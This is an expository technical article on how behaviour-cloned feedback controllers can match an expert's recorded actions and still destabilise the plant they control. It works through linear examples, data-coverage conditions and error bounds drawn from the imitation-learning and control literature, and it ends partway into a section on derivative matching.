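# Behaviour cloning of stabilising controllers: how a policy that matches its expert can destabilise a system

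## Feedback control, stability and learning from demonstrations

A stabilising controller, such as an autopilot or the balance controller of a legged robot, keeps a physical system near a target by measuring how far the system has strayed and acting to reduce the deviation. Engineers usually derive such a controller from a model of the system and a mathematical objective. Sometimes the objective is hard to write down, as with comfortable driving, and sometimes a good controller exists but runs too slowly for the hardware. In these cases, engineers can record an expert, meaning a competent controller or person, and fit a new controller to the recorded actions. This is called behaviour cloning, and the new controller is called the clone. The method treats control as a problem of predicting what the expert would do given the present condition of the system. Even a clone that predicts the expert's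 actions well may drive the system away from a target that the expert held without difficulty.

Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, simulated a Boeing 747 in level flight at 40,000 feet, disturbed by wind. Their expert was an optimal controller for the simulated aircraft, with random errors added to its commands. They fitted a linear controller to recorded pairs of aircraft state and command, varying the number of pairs and repeating the exercise with ten random seeds. They then computed a long-run average of squared deviations and squared commands for each controller. For some fitted controllers this average was infinite, which means that the aircraft's deviations grow without limit when the controller flies it. This is partly because the data were few and noisy, but a cloned controller can also fail when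 its error on held-out recordings is very small, as a one-variable example below shows.

### Plants, controllers and stability

The *plant* is the system being controlled, here the aircraft, without its controller. Its *state* is the list of numbers that, together with later inputs and disturbances, determines how the plant will move next. For the 747, Palan and colleagues use four numbers: the velocity along the body of the aircraft, the velocity perpendicular to the body, the pitch angle and the pitch rate, all as deviations from steady flight. The *action* is what the controller sets, here the elevator angle and the thrust. A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions, and here it means the same as a controller. *Feedback* means that the action depends on the measured state, so each action affects the next state and, through it, the next action. Time advances in steps, and the *horizon*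 is the number of steps in a run.

The simplest useful model of a plant is linear:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x is the state and u the action. The matrix A describes how the state evolves when nobody acts on it, and B describes how actions enter. (Palan and colleagues add a random term for the wind.) Engineers often approximate a nonlinear plant by a linear one near its operating point, so the model has a wider reach than it might appear to have. A linear controller sets u = Kx, where K is the gain matrix. Substituting this into the model gives the motion of plant and controller together:

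x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t)

Without a controller, the state after t steps is Aᵗ times the starting state. A plant is *open-loop stable* if this shrinks to zero from every starting state, which happens exactly when the spectral radius of A, its largest absolute eigenvalue, is below 1. The 747 model is not open-loop stable, because the determinant of the published matrix A is about 1.78. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so at least one of them must exceed 1 in absolute value. With a controller attached, A + BK replaces A, and the plant and controller together are *closed-loop stable* when the spectral radius of A + BK is below 1. Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, use this condition to define which fitted controllers are acceptable.

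The two properties are independent of each other. With a single state variable and B = 1, the spectral radius is just the absolute value of A or of A + K, and all four combinations are easy to produce:

| Plant alone | Plant with controller | A | K | A + K | Deviation of 1 after 20 steps, uncontrolled | The same, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.000001 |
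| Stable | Unstable | 0.9 | −2.0 | −1.1 | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| Unstable | Stable | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 38 | 0.000001 |
| Unstable | Unstable | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 38 | 6.7 |

With A = 0.9 and K = −2.0, the controller overcorrects, and each action moves the state past the target to a slightly greater distance on the other side. The plant would have settled without the controller, which makes it unstable. With A = 1.2 and K = −0.1, the correction has the right sign but is too weak, so it only slows the divergence.

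The same arithmetic shows how a clone can pass its test and fail in operation. Let A = 1.2 and let the expert use K = −0.3, so that deviations shrink by a tenth at every step. If the fit gives K = −0.15 instead, deviations grow by 5% a step. Suppose the expert has kept the plant so close to its target that the recorded deviations are around 0.01. On those recordings the clone's action differs from the expert's by about 0.0015. This is half the expert's own action of 0.003, but it looks negligible in absolute units, and noise in the recordings may well swamp it. When the clone takes over from a deviation of 0.01, the deviation passes 1 after 95 steps. The better an expert regulates its plant, the smaller the recorded deviations, and the less a wrong gain adds to the fitting error. With several state variables, a wrong gain can even produce exactly zero error on the recordings, because the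 expert's runs may leave some directions of the state space unvisited.

### Incremental stability

A nonlinear plant has no single matrix whose eigenvalues settle the matter. The theory of cloning therefore often relies on a property that compares whole trajectories. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a version called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take a plant x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and run it twice, from starting states x(1) and x′(1) and with action sequences u and u′. The plant has the property if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every such pair of runs,

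‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖, with the sum over k = 1, …, t.

The left side is the distance between the two runs after t steps. The first term on the right bounds the contribution of the different starting points, and it shrinks by a factor of ρ at every step. The sum bounds the contribution of all the differences in actions so far. A difference at step k has weight Cρ^(t−k), so recent differences count most. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, for instance, an initial gap contributes at most 70% of its original size after ten steps and about 1% after fifty. Two action sequences that differ by d at every step can push the runs apart by at most Cd/(1 − ρ), or 20d, no matter how long the runs last.

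The constant C is needed because a stable system may amplify a deviation before shrinking it. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has spectral radius 0.5, yet it maps the state (0, 1) to (10, 0.5) in one step, and the state decays to zero only later. This temporary growth does not occur in a stable system with one state variable and B = 1. The plant with A = 0.9 satisfies the inequality with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, while the plant with A = 1.2 is unstable and violates it whatever the constants.

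"Incremental" means that the property compares any two runs, which is a stronger requirement than returning to one target. Simchowitz and colleagues describe the property as essentially the strongest form of incremental stability. It also applies to a plant together with a policy π, with the action replaced by π(x) + u, where u is a disturbance added to the policy's action. This form suits cloning because a clone's action is the expert's action plus an error, which can be treated as u. A stable expert loop guarantees that bounded errors have bounded effects, but not that the clone's errors stay bounded. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that if the clone destabilises the plant, these disturbances grow exponentially.

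### Behaviour cloning and its two errors

Behaviour cloning starts from recorded pairs of states x_k and expert actions u_k. In the formulation of Havens and Hu, the fit chooses the policy K that minimises

(1/N) Σ l(K(x_k), u_k) + r(K)

where N is the number of pairs, l is a loss such as the squared difference between the two actions, and r is a penalty against overfitting. For a linear policy a common choice of r is the sum of the squared entries of the gain matrix. Neither A nor B occurs anywhere in this objective, whereas closed-loop stability depends on A + BK. The fit therefore has no term that favours a stabilising controller over a destabilising one that matches the data equally well. The penalty may even do some harm, since it pulls the gains towards zero, and a gain of zero leaves the plant to itself.

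Two measures of error keep the fit and the operation apart. The *on-expert error* compares the actions of clone and expert on states that the expert visits. Zhang and colleagues define it as the expected sum, over a run of T steps, of

‖π̂(x(t)) − u(t)‖²

where π̂ is the clone and both x(t) and u(t) come from the expert's demonstrations; dividing by T gives an average per step. This is the ordinary test error of supervised learning. The *trajectory error* lets clone and expert each run the plant from the same start and compares where they go. In the definition of Zhang and colleagues, each step adds the squared distance between the two states plus the squared distance between the two actions, with a cap of 1 per step so that a rare runaway does not dominate the average. In the one-variable example above, the on-expert error stays tiny throughout, while from about the 95th step onwards every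 further step adds the full 1 to the trajectory error. *Compounding error* is the growth of the second quantity beyond the first as the horizon gets longer.

How much can go wrong also depends on what the learner may do after the recording ends. Simchowitz and colleagues study the non-interactive setting, in which the learner has no further contact with the expert or the plant. This setting includes behaviour cloning and methods that infer the expert's objective from the same fixed recordings. In interactive settings, the clone runs the plant and the expert supplies correct actions for the states that come up, as in DAgger (dataset aggregation). These settings require an expert who remains available and a plant that can withstand the clone's early attempts.

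### Early history

The problem has been known for about as long as the method has existed. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University using a camera image and a laser range finder. Pomerleau trained this first version without a human expert, on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the road curvature that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. On new simulated images, the network came within two output units (of 45) of the correct curvature about 90% of the time, and it drove the van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau planned to train the network on a person's driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

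In 1991, Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network could learn a road in about five minutes while a person drove. However, a person who drives well stays in the middle of the lane and so never demonstrates a recovery. To supply the missing examples, Pomerleau's software shifted every camera image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven times to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the driver's steering direction for each shift. The labels on the shifted images were therefore calculated from the vehicle's position rather than demonstrated by the driver. With this addition, the network drove on several kinds of road at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

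The name "behavioural cloning" comes from a separate line of work on human skill. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, credits the first demonstration of the method to Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie, who applied it to balancing a pole in 1990. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, then cloned pilots in a flight simulator. Three people each flew a fixed plan thirty times, from take-off to landing, which produced about 90,000 recorded events. A program turned each pilot's records into decision trees, one for every control in every stage of the flight, and the trees flew the simulated aircraft as an autopilot. Because a pilot reacts to what happened a moment earlier, the researchers matched each action with an earlier state, but they had to guess what the pilot had responded to. Bratko (1997) lists work by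 other groups that cloned crane operators and the pilots of a simulated F-16.

These clones could work very well within their range. The autopilots flew more smoothly than the pilots they were cloned from, because the program that built the trees had pruned away many of the pilots' accidental movements. Yet Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, concluded that such controllers were brittle and could fail entirely outside the training data. Fox and Boots, in *Learning Dynamic Policies from Demonstration*, describe the same pattern in Pomerleau's network and in a later policy for a small aircraft. Both occasionally brought their vehicle closer to obstacles than any demonstration had, and could not recover properly from there. So researchers had seen that errors lead to unfamiliar states, where the clone errs again, well before there was any theory of how fast the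 errors grow.

### Present uses

Much behaviour cloning today copies another controller rather than a human. Model predictive control is a common expert. At every step it solves an optimisation problem over the next stretch of time, applies the first action and starts again. It handles limits on speed or steering angle well, but the repeated optimisation takes a lot of computation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to run the controller offline, collect its states and inputs, and train a neural network to approximate it. The main reasons it gives are the network's speed and constant running time. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to steering a physical vehicle. They note that two steering commands with similar errors can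 have very different consequences, particularly near a sharp bend or at a steering limit.

Robotics is the other large field of use, and there the demonstrations often come from people, since a skill such as gripping a wet cup with the right force is easier to show than to specify. Many recent robot policies are generative models, which can represent several ways of doing a task. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) identifies compounding error as the main difference between imitating an expert and ordinary supervised learning. This remains a concern with larger models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, cautions that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy acts on its own observations, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the robot will meet.

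## What demonstrations reveal about a linear controller and what they leave undetermined

For a linear controller, we can determine exactly whether demonstrations cover the states that matter, whereas this is usually a matter of judgement. Suppose the expert applies u = Kx without noise, and let the demonstrated subspace V be the span of the recorded states. A clone with gain matrix K̂ has zero error on the recordings exactly when K̂x = Kx for every recorded state x. Because both controllers are linear, they then agree on all of V, so the difference Δ = K̂ − K sends every vector in V to zero. The recordings do not restrict what Δ does in directions outside V.

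If the plant has n state variables and m actions, and V has r dimensions, then the gain matrix has m(n − r) undetermined degrees of freedom. With ten state variables, three actions and recordings that span eight dimensions, there are six, and infinitely many gain matrices fit the recordings with zero error. More recordings from the same eight dimensions would not reduce this number.

### The clone that least squares selects

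Fitting software nevertheless returns a single matrix. Write the recorded states as the columns of a matrix X and the actions as the columns of U, so that U = KX. Minimum-norm least squares picks, from all the matrices with the smallest error, the one with the smallest sum of squared entries:

K̂ = UX⁺ = KXX⁺ = KP

Here X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, and P is the orthogonal projection onto V. Every other zero-error clone equals KP plus a nonzero matrix that vanishes on V. Because the two parts act on perpendicular directions, the clone's sum of squared entries is the total of the sums for each part, so the extra part increases it. The selected clone therefore copies the expert inside V and takes no action against a deviation perpendicular to V.

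A weight penalty gives nearly the same result. If the fit minimises the mean squared action error plus λ times the sum of squared gains, the clone's response perpendicular to V is zero for every positive λ. Inside V the penalty shrinks the gains, so that along a principal direction of the recordings with mean squared deviation s², the clone keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the expert's gain. The result approaches KP as λ goes to zero, but λ has to be small compared with s², which a good expert makes tiny. In the earlier one-variable example, where the expert's gain was −0.3 and s² was about 0.0001, a penalty of λ = 0.0001 roughly halves the gain to the destabilising value of −0.15. Plain gradient descent on the squared error also reaches KP if the gains start at zero, because each update is built from recorded states and so stays in V. If the gains start at random values, they keep those values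 in the unvisited directions.

If the expert's runs stay within V, the plant under the minimum-norm clone has the same eigenvalues inside V as it does under the expert. The remaining eigenvalues are those of (I − P)A on the directions perpendicular to V, and they do not depend on the controller.

### A two-variable example

Let A = diag(1.2, 0.9), let B be the identity and let the expert use K = diag(−0.7, −0.4). The first state variable diverges without control and the second decays to zero. Both halve at every step under the expert. Suppose every demonstration starts on the second axis, so the first variable is always zero. A run from (0, 1) then visits (0, 0.5), (0, 0.25) and so on, with actions (0, −0.4), (0, −0.2) and so on.

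These recordings fix the second column of the gain matrix at (0, −0.4). The first column can be any pair (a, b). The closed loop has eigenvalues 1.2 + a and 0.5, so it is stable when a lies between −2.2 and −0.2. The expert has a = −0.7, but the minimum-norm clone has gain matrix diag(0, −0.4), so a = 0. The clone's error on the recordings is exactly zero, yet its closed loop has an eigenvalue of 1.2. Under the clone, a disturbance of 0.001 on the first axis grows to about 1.5 after 40 steps, whereas the expert would have reduced it to about 10⁻¹⁵.

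Starting a single demonstration at (1, 1), where both variables are far from zero, does not help much. The expert halves both variables at each step, so the whole run stays on one line and V still has one dimension. The minimum-norm clone now has rows (−0.35, −0.35) and (−0.2, −0.2). It reproduces every action in the demonstration, but its closed loop has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.05, so it is still unstable. A second run from any state off this line would determine the expert's controller uniquely.

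If all the demonstrations had started on the first axis instead, the clone would have been diag(−0.7, 0) and the loop would have been stable, with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.9. The demonstrations would never have visited the second axis, but the plant settles there without control. This reasoning relies on the two variables not influencing each other. If they do, a clone that matches the demonstrations exactly can destabilise even a plant that is stable on its own.

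*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) contains a very similar construction with random starting states. The plant has A = diag(2, 2, 0, …, 0) and B equal to the identity, and the expert uses K = −A, which brings any state to zero in one step. Each of m demonstrations starts on the first axis with probability 1 − 1/m and on the second with probability 1/m. For large m, the chance that no demonstration starts on the second axis is about 37%. In that case, a clone that applies no control along the second axis has zero training error, but its state doubles at every step when it starts there. Although such starts are rare, the expected error over T steps is at least 4(2^T − 1)/m, which exceeds four million for a thousand demonstrations and 30 steps. The paper uses the example to argue for a constraint that excludes destabilising policies from the fit.

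### How good regulation hides the gain

In both examples, the quality of the expert is part of the problem, because a good expert removes deviations quickly and a recording shows how it corrects a deviation only while the deviation lasts. The expert in the two-variable example reduces a deviation of 1 to 0.001 in ten steps. The one-step expert with K = −A is the extreme case, because only the starting state of each run is informative.

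A slower expert can reveal more about its gains. If the expert's gains are instead diag(−0.3, −0.4), the first variable shrinks by only a tenth per step while the second still halves. A run from (1, 1) then passes through (0.9, 0.5), which lies on a different line through the origin. Two time steps therefore determine the whole gain matrix, whereas the original, faster expert's run from (1, 1) would not determine it however long it lasted.

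Held-out recordings do not expose the gap. They come from the same expert and the same kinds of starting state, so they also lie in V, where Δ is zero. All of the infinitely many clones therefore have a held-out error of exactly zero, including those that destabilise the plant. If the direction missing from the training data is merely rare, it is very likely to be missing from the held-out data too. In the random-start construction above, a held-out set one tenth the size of the training set would miss the second axis about 90% of the time.

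The singular values of the matrix of recorded states measure how much the recordings vary along each direction, and a value of zero marks a direction in which the gain is undetermined. Engineers can find these directions without running the clone, but they need a model or a new experiment to tell whether the plant is unstable in them.

### Persistent excitation

A version of this problem has arisen for decades in system identification, the task of estimating the plant's matrices A and B from recordings. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, show that noise-free recordings determine A and B if and only if the recorded states and actions, stacked into one matrix, have rank n + m. The actions must therefore vary in ways that the states do not explain. Engineers usually achieve this with a *persistently exciting* input. An input sequence is persistently exciting of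 order L if its stretches of L consecutive values span all mL dimensions. A random signal normally satisfies this, while a constant one fails for any order above 1.

An expert that applies u = Kx cannot supply such data, because each action is a fixed linear combination of the state variables. The stacked matrix of states and actions therefore has rank at most n, however long the recording. For any matrix E, a plant with A − EK and B + E in place of A and B would have produced identical recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to construct two plants that a learner cannot tell apart.

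Cloning requires less of the data than identification does, because recovering K requires the states alone to have rank n. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example, although they do not present it as cloning. Their plant has two state variables and one action, and is unstable without control. The recorded states are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), each with the action −1. This determines the gain as (−1, −0.5), which gives a stable loop whose eigenvalues have absolute value 0.87, but infinitely many pairs of A and B remain compatible with the data.

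They also prove that this rank condition is necessary. The recordings do not distinguish the true plant from the others compatible with them, so a method that relies on the recordings alone can guarantee stability only by finding a gain that stabilises every compatible plant. Such a gain exists only if the recorded states span the state space. For recordings of a stabilising linear expert, spanning is also sufficient, and the expert's own gain is the only one with the guarantee. In the two-variable example, the first variable might multiply by 1.2 per step or by 5, and no single gain stabilises every possible plant.

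Several researchers have asked whether prior knowledge could replace data from the missing directions. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) shows that knowing B exactly is not enough, because the states must still span the space. *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability* (Shakouri, van Waarde and colleagues, 2025) considers a plant known to be stabilisable, meaning that some controller stabilises it. In cloning, the expert's success proves that such a controller exists. This knowledge helps in some cases where the states do not span the space. If the actions cannot push the plant out of the visited subspace, the remaining directions must settle by themselves, and the controller may ignore them. Establishing this from data, however, requires recorded actions that vary independently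 of the states, which the actions of a noise-free linear expert never do. Knowing that the plant is controllable, so that suitable actions can steer it to any state, does not relax the data requirements.

For plants whose states span only a subspace, *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference* (2025) uses a version of the rank condition to design controllers from low-dimensional data. This suits a plant that stays in the subspace, but not one that a disturbance such as a gust of wind can push out of it. The more direct remedy is to make the demonstrations more varied. Zhang and colleagues link noise injection to persistent excitation, because under a controllability condition the injected noise spreads the expert's states in every direction.

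### Demonstrations that suffice

If V is the whole state space, Δ must be zero everywhere and the clone equals the expert, so it stabilises any plant the expert stabilises, including one that is unstable on its own. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* that, without noise in the actions, n linearly independent states and the corresponding actions are enough to recover the expert. If the states are the columns of X and the actions are the columns of U, the gain matrix is K = UX⁻¹. The states may come from one run or several. The Boeing 747 model has four state variables, so four records with linearly independent states would be enough if the commands contained no random errors.

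Sultangazin, Pannocchi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control from Expert Demonstrations*, extend the idea to nonlinear plants and experts. They assume the plant's equations are known and the plant is *feedback linearisable*. This means a change of coordinates and a preliminary feedback turn the plant into a chain in which each coordinate is the rate of change of the one before it and a new input drives the last. They require n + 1 demonstrations, each of length T, that are affinely independent in the new coordinates at every moment. That is, subtracting one demonstration from the others leaves n linearly independent differences. One of the demonstrations is trivial, with the plant resting at its target.

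Their clone is not a fitted gain matrix. At each moment it writes the current state as a combination of the demonstrated states at the same point in their runs, and it applies the same combination of the demonstrated inputs. The transformed plant is linear, so a combination of demonstrated trajectories is itself a possible trajectory. Let Z(t) be the matrix whose columns are the demonstrated states at time t, measured from the trivial demonstration. Over one interval of length T, the clone takes a state z to

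Z(T)Z(0)⁻¹z

The expert drives all its runs towards the target, so Z(T) becomes small as T grows. Once T is long enough, Z(T)Z(0)⁻¹ has norm below 1, and the state shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every interval before the clone starts again at the beginning of the demonstrations. Engineers can calculate this norm from the recordings before running the clone, and it is much more informative about stability than the error on held-out actions.

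Sultangazin and colleagues tested the method on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. The state had nine components (position, velocity and acceleration in three dimensions), so they recorded ten demonstrations, including the trivial one. These came from a simulation in which an existing nonlinear controller brought the quadrotor to rest, and the researchers used two seconds of each. The clone then flew the real quadrotor along a figure of eight from five starting positions. Its tracking error was on the order of centimetres and comparable to the expert's, although it took longer to settle. Both controllers left a small error when the quadrotor was supposed to hold still, which the researchers attribute to a delay of several milliseconds in sending commands. They also simulated a ball rolling on a tilting beam, which is not feedback linearisable. After embedding this system in a larger one,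 they needed five demonstrations for four state variables, and the clone again behaved much like the expert.

The method can work from so few demonstrations because it uses the plant's equations, which ordinary behaviour cloning does not have. Sultangazin, Pannocchi and colleagues concede in *Watch and Learn*, a shorter conference paper on the same method, that the plant is rarely known completely in tasks where people want to learn from demonstrations. The longer paper cites a follow-up that covers unknown plants with one input and one output.

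*Imitation and Transfer Learning for LQG Control* (Guo, Al Makdah and colleagues, 2023) assumes a linear plant and an optimal expert but does not require the plant's equations. In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, random noise disturbs the plant and its l measured outputs, and the controller minimises the long-run average of a quadratic cost. The optimal controller estimates the state from the measurements and multiplies the estimate by a gain matrix. The learner sees neither the state nor the estimate. However, the expert's next action is also a fixed linear function of its last n actions and the last n sets of measurements, so the learner can fit that function instead.

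A rank calculation gives the number of samples needed. With one action, each window of past actions and measurements holds n(l + 1) numbers, and Guo and colleagues show that the expert's windows span all these dimensions. The learner therefore needs n(l + 1) windows, and since successive windows overlap, a single recording of n(l + 2) − 1 samples contains them. A pseudo-inverse then gives the controller exactly. This works despite noise in the plant, because the noise affects the expert's actions only through measurements that the learner also has, and it even helps by keeping the windows varied. With several actions, the subspace problem returns: the windows no longer span the whole space of past actions and measurements, so more than one controller matches the recordings.

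A learner can manage with a shorter demonstration if it also has recordings of the same plant controlled under other cost functions. The controller is the product of two matrices, one for estimation and one that depends on the cost. Once the learner has recovered the estimation matrix from earlier tasks, it needs only 2n + m − 1 samples for a new one. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a chemical reactor that is unstable without control and has four state variables, one action and one measurement. The formulas give 11 samples without the earlier tasks and 8 with them. A second measurement would raise the first figure to 15 and leave the second at 8.

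These counts assume exact recordings of an expert that makes no errors. When the expert's actions contain noise, no fixed number of data points determines the controller exactly, but the estimate improves gradually with more data. Zhang, Kang and colleagues find that the error scales with the number of parameters divided by the number of data points. They tested this on a plant with four state variables, which the learner observed only through 50 measurements, so a direct fit had to estimate 100 gains. Learning a shared four-dimensional representation from nine other controllers of the same plant reduced the number to estimate to eight. Controllers cloned this way stabilised the plant more often than direct fits did, especially when demonstrations of the new controller were scarce.

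### How large a gain error a loop tolerates

An inexact gain still stabilises the plant if it stays within the stable range. The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), for example, is stable for gains between −2.2 and −0.2. An expert with a gain of −0.22 keeps it stable, multiplying deviations by 0.98 per step. An estimate of −0.19 is off by only 0.03, but it multiplies deviations by 1.01 per step, so they double about every 70 steps. The loop stays stable only if the estimate is off by less than 0.02 towards zero, the direction in which a weight penalty pushes it, or by less than about 2 in the other direction.

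With a tighter expert, the clone can have a larger gain error before the loop becomes unstable, but the recordings contain smaller deviations, so the two effects compete. The table compares four experts on this plant when random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.001 push the state at every step. The last column is the tolerated gain error times the typical deviation, which is the typical action error at the edge of stability.

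| Expert gain | Deviation multiplies by | Gain error tolerated towards zero | Typical recorded deviation | Action error at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0050 | 0.00010 |
| −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0023 | 0.00023 |
| −0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0012 | 0.00058 |
| −1.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0010 | 0.00100 |

The wider margin matters more here. Suppose the recorded actions contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.001, in line with the noisy linear expert that Havens and Hu assume. For the tolerated gain error to equal two standard errors of the estimate, the learner needs about 400 samples from the first expert but only 12 from the third. Good regulation is therefore mainly a problem when disturbances fail to reach some direction of the state space or are absent from the demonstrations. A strong expert is safer to clone if disturbances keep reaching every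 direction.

With several state variables, the spectral radius alone does not give the margin. Let M = A + BK be the expert's closed-loop matrix, and let J be the sum of the norms of I, M, M² and all further powers. The clone's loop is certain to be stable if

‖K̂ − K‖ < 1/(J‖B‖)

For a single variable with B = 1 and M between 0 and 1, J is 1/(1 − M), so the bound gives the tolerances towards zero in the table. J is much larger for a loop with temporary growth. The earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has the same spectral radius as the third expert's loop in the table, but its J is about 41. With B equal to the identity, the bound guarantees stability only for gain errors below 0.024. The bound is nearly tight here, because an error of 0.025 in the lower left entry already produces an eigenvalue of 1.

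Engineers do not observe the gain error, only the action error on recorded states. Zhang, Kang and colleagues connect the two through the smallest variance of the expert's state in any direction, λ_min. A gain error in that direction adds the least to the action error, so it is the hardest to notice. Their guarantee requires the mean squared action error to be below a constant times

λ_min/(J²‖B‖²)

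The result assumes that disturbances act in every direction, which keeps λ_min above zero. If the demonstrations barely visit some direction, the permitted action error is very small. If they never visit it, the permitted error is zero, and even a perfect fit does not guarantee stability.

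## How a small fitting error becomes a large error in operation

For a linear plant, an exact formula connects the clone's errors on the expert's states to the distance between their runs. Let x_e(t) be the state when the expert runs the plant and x_c(t) the state when the clone runs it from the same start. Their difference e(t) = x_c(t) − x_e(t) begins at zero. With Δ = K̂ − K as before, subtracting one equation of motion from the other gives

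e(t+1) = (A + BK̂)x_c(t) − (A + BK)x_e(t)

We can rearrange this in two ways. Replacing x_c by x_e + e gives the clone-loop form:

e(t+1) = (A + BK̂)e(t) + BΔx_e(t)

Replacing x_e by x_c − e gives the expert-loop form:

e(t+1) = (A + BK)e(t) + BΔx_c(t)

Both are exact. They also hold when random disturbances act on the plant, provided the disturbances are the same in both runs, because they cancel when one run is subtracted from the other.

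In the clone-loop form, the error added at each step comes from Δx_e, the clone's action error on the expert's states, which the on-expert error measures. But the existing error evolves under the clone's loop, and the recordings do not show whether that loop is stable. In the expert-loop form, the existing error evolves under a loop known to be stable, but the added error comes from Δx_c, the clone's mistakes in states that only the clone visits.

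In the expert-loop form, the disturbance BΔx_c is proportional to the clone's own state, so it grows as the clone strays and can destabilise the clone even when the expert is stable. In the earlier one-variable example, with gains of −0.3 for the expert and −0.15 for the clone, the expert's loop removes 10% of the error at every step. Once the expert has reached its target, the clone's whole state is error, and the disturbance adds back 15% of it, so the error grows by 5% a step.

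The clone-loop form gives the same result and shows how little error the recordings need to contain. From a starting deviation of 0.01, the errors added at each step sum to only 0.015 over an infinitely long run, and by step 20 each new error is below 0.0002. But the clone's loop multiplies the accumulated error by 1.05 at each step, so e is already 0.025 at step 20 and keeps growing.

### When the expert's stability is enough

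The feedback from the clone's state to its own errors dies out if the gain error is small enough. Let M = A + BK and let J be the sum of the norms of I, M, M² and so on, as in the previous section. Let δ be the clone's largest action error on the expert's run, and E the largest distance between the two runs. Because Δx_c = Δx_e + Δe, adding up the effects of all past disturbances in the expert-loop form gives

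E ≤ J‖B‖(δ + ‖Δ‖E)

If J‖B‖‖Δ‖ is below 1, solving for E gives

E ≤ J‖B‖δ / (1 − J‖B‖‖Δ‖)

Control engineers call this kind of requirement a *small-gain condition*. The expert's loop turns an action error into a state deviation at most J‖B‖ times as large, and Δ turns a state deviation into a new action error at most ‖Δ‖ times as large. If the product of these two factors is below 1, the error shrinks each time it goes through both steps. The threshold is the same as the stability margin for gain errors in the previous section, but the formula also bounds how far the runs separate.

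The error on the expert's trajectories affects only the numerator, through δ. The denominator depends on the gain error Δ in every direction, including those absent from the demonstrations. A low test error therefore helps only if something else keeps ‖Δ‖ small.

For the expert with gain −0.3, J is 10. For a clone with gain −0.25, the product of J and the size of the gain error is 0.5. From a start of 0.01, the bound on E is 0.01, but the runs separate by at most 0.0026. The clone with gain −0.15 has a product of 1.5, so the bound does not apply, and this clone diverges. A clone with gain −1.2 has a product of 9, yet it brings the plant to its target in a single step. The condition is sufficient for stability but far from necessary, because it ignores the sign of the gain error.

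### When the clone's own loop is stable

The clone-loop form suggests a different guarantee. If the clone's loop is stable, old errors fade, and the total effect stays in proportion to the errors on the expert's states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a version for nonlinear plants. They measure performance by a cost that adds up over the run. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and a small change in the state or action changes the cost by no more than the size of the change. Suppose the plant and clone together have exponential incremental stability with constants C and ρ, and the clone is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its actions in two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Then the clone's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

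C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × on-expert error

The on-expert error here is the expected sum of the distances between the two policies' actions over the expert's run, without squaring.

The argument compares runs that begin under the expert and switch to the clone partway. Moving the switch one step earlier changes one action by d, the clone's error in a state on the expert's path, and changes the cost of that step by at most d. After s further steps, the states differ by at most Cρ^(s−1)d and the clone's actions by at most L times as much. Over all later steps, these differences change the cost by at most C(1 + L)d/(1 − ρ). Since C is at least 1, the total change, including the first step, is at most C(2 + L)d/(1 − ρ). Moving the switch from the end of the run to the beginning therefore changes the cost by at most the sum of one such term for every step.

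With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 60, however long the run lasts. The lemma assumes that the clone's loop is stable, but not that the bare plant or the expert's loop is. Its weakness is that behaviour cloning does not ensure a stable clone. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knows the plant could search only among policies that stabilise it, although the search may be slow. Without that knowledge, the clone can be unstable even when the plant and the expert are both stable, as the next section shows.

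### Matching derivatives as well as actions

Another approach is to keep the gain error small by measuring it directly. *TaSIL* (Taylor series imitation learning; Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for nonlinear plants by adding derivatives to what the clone must match.

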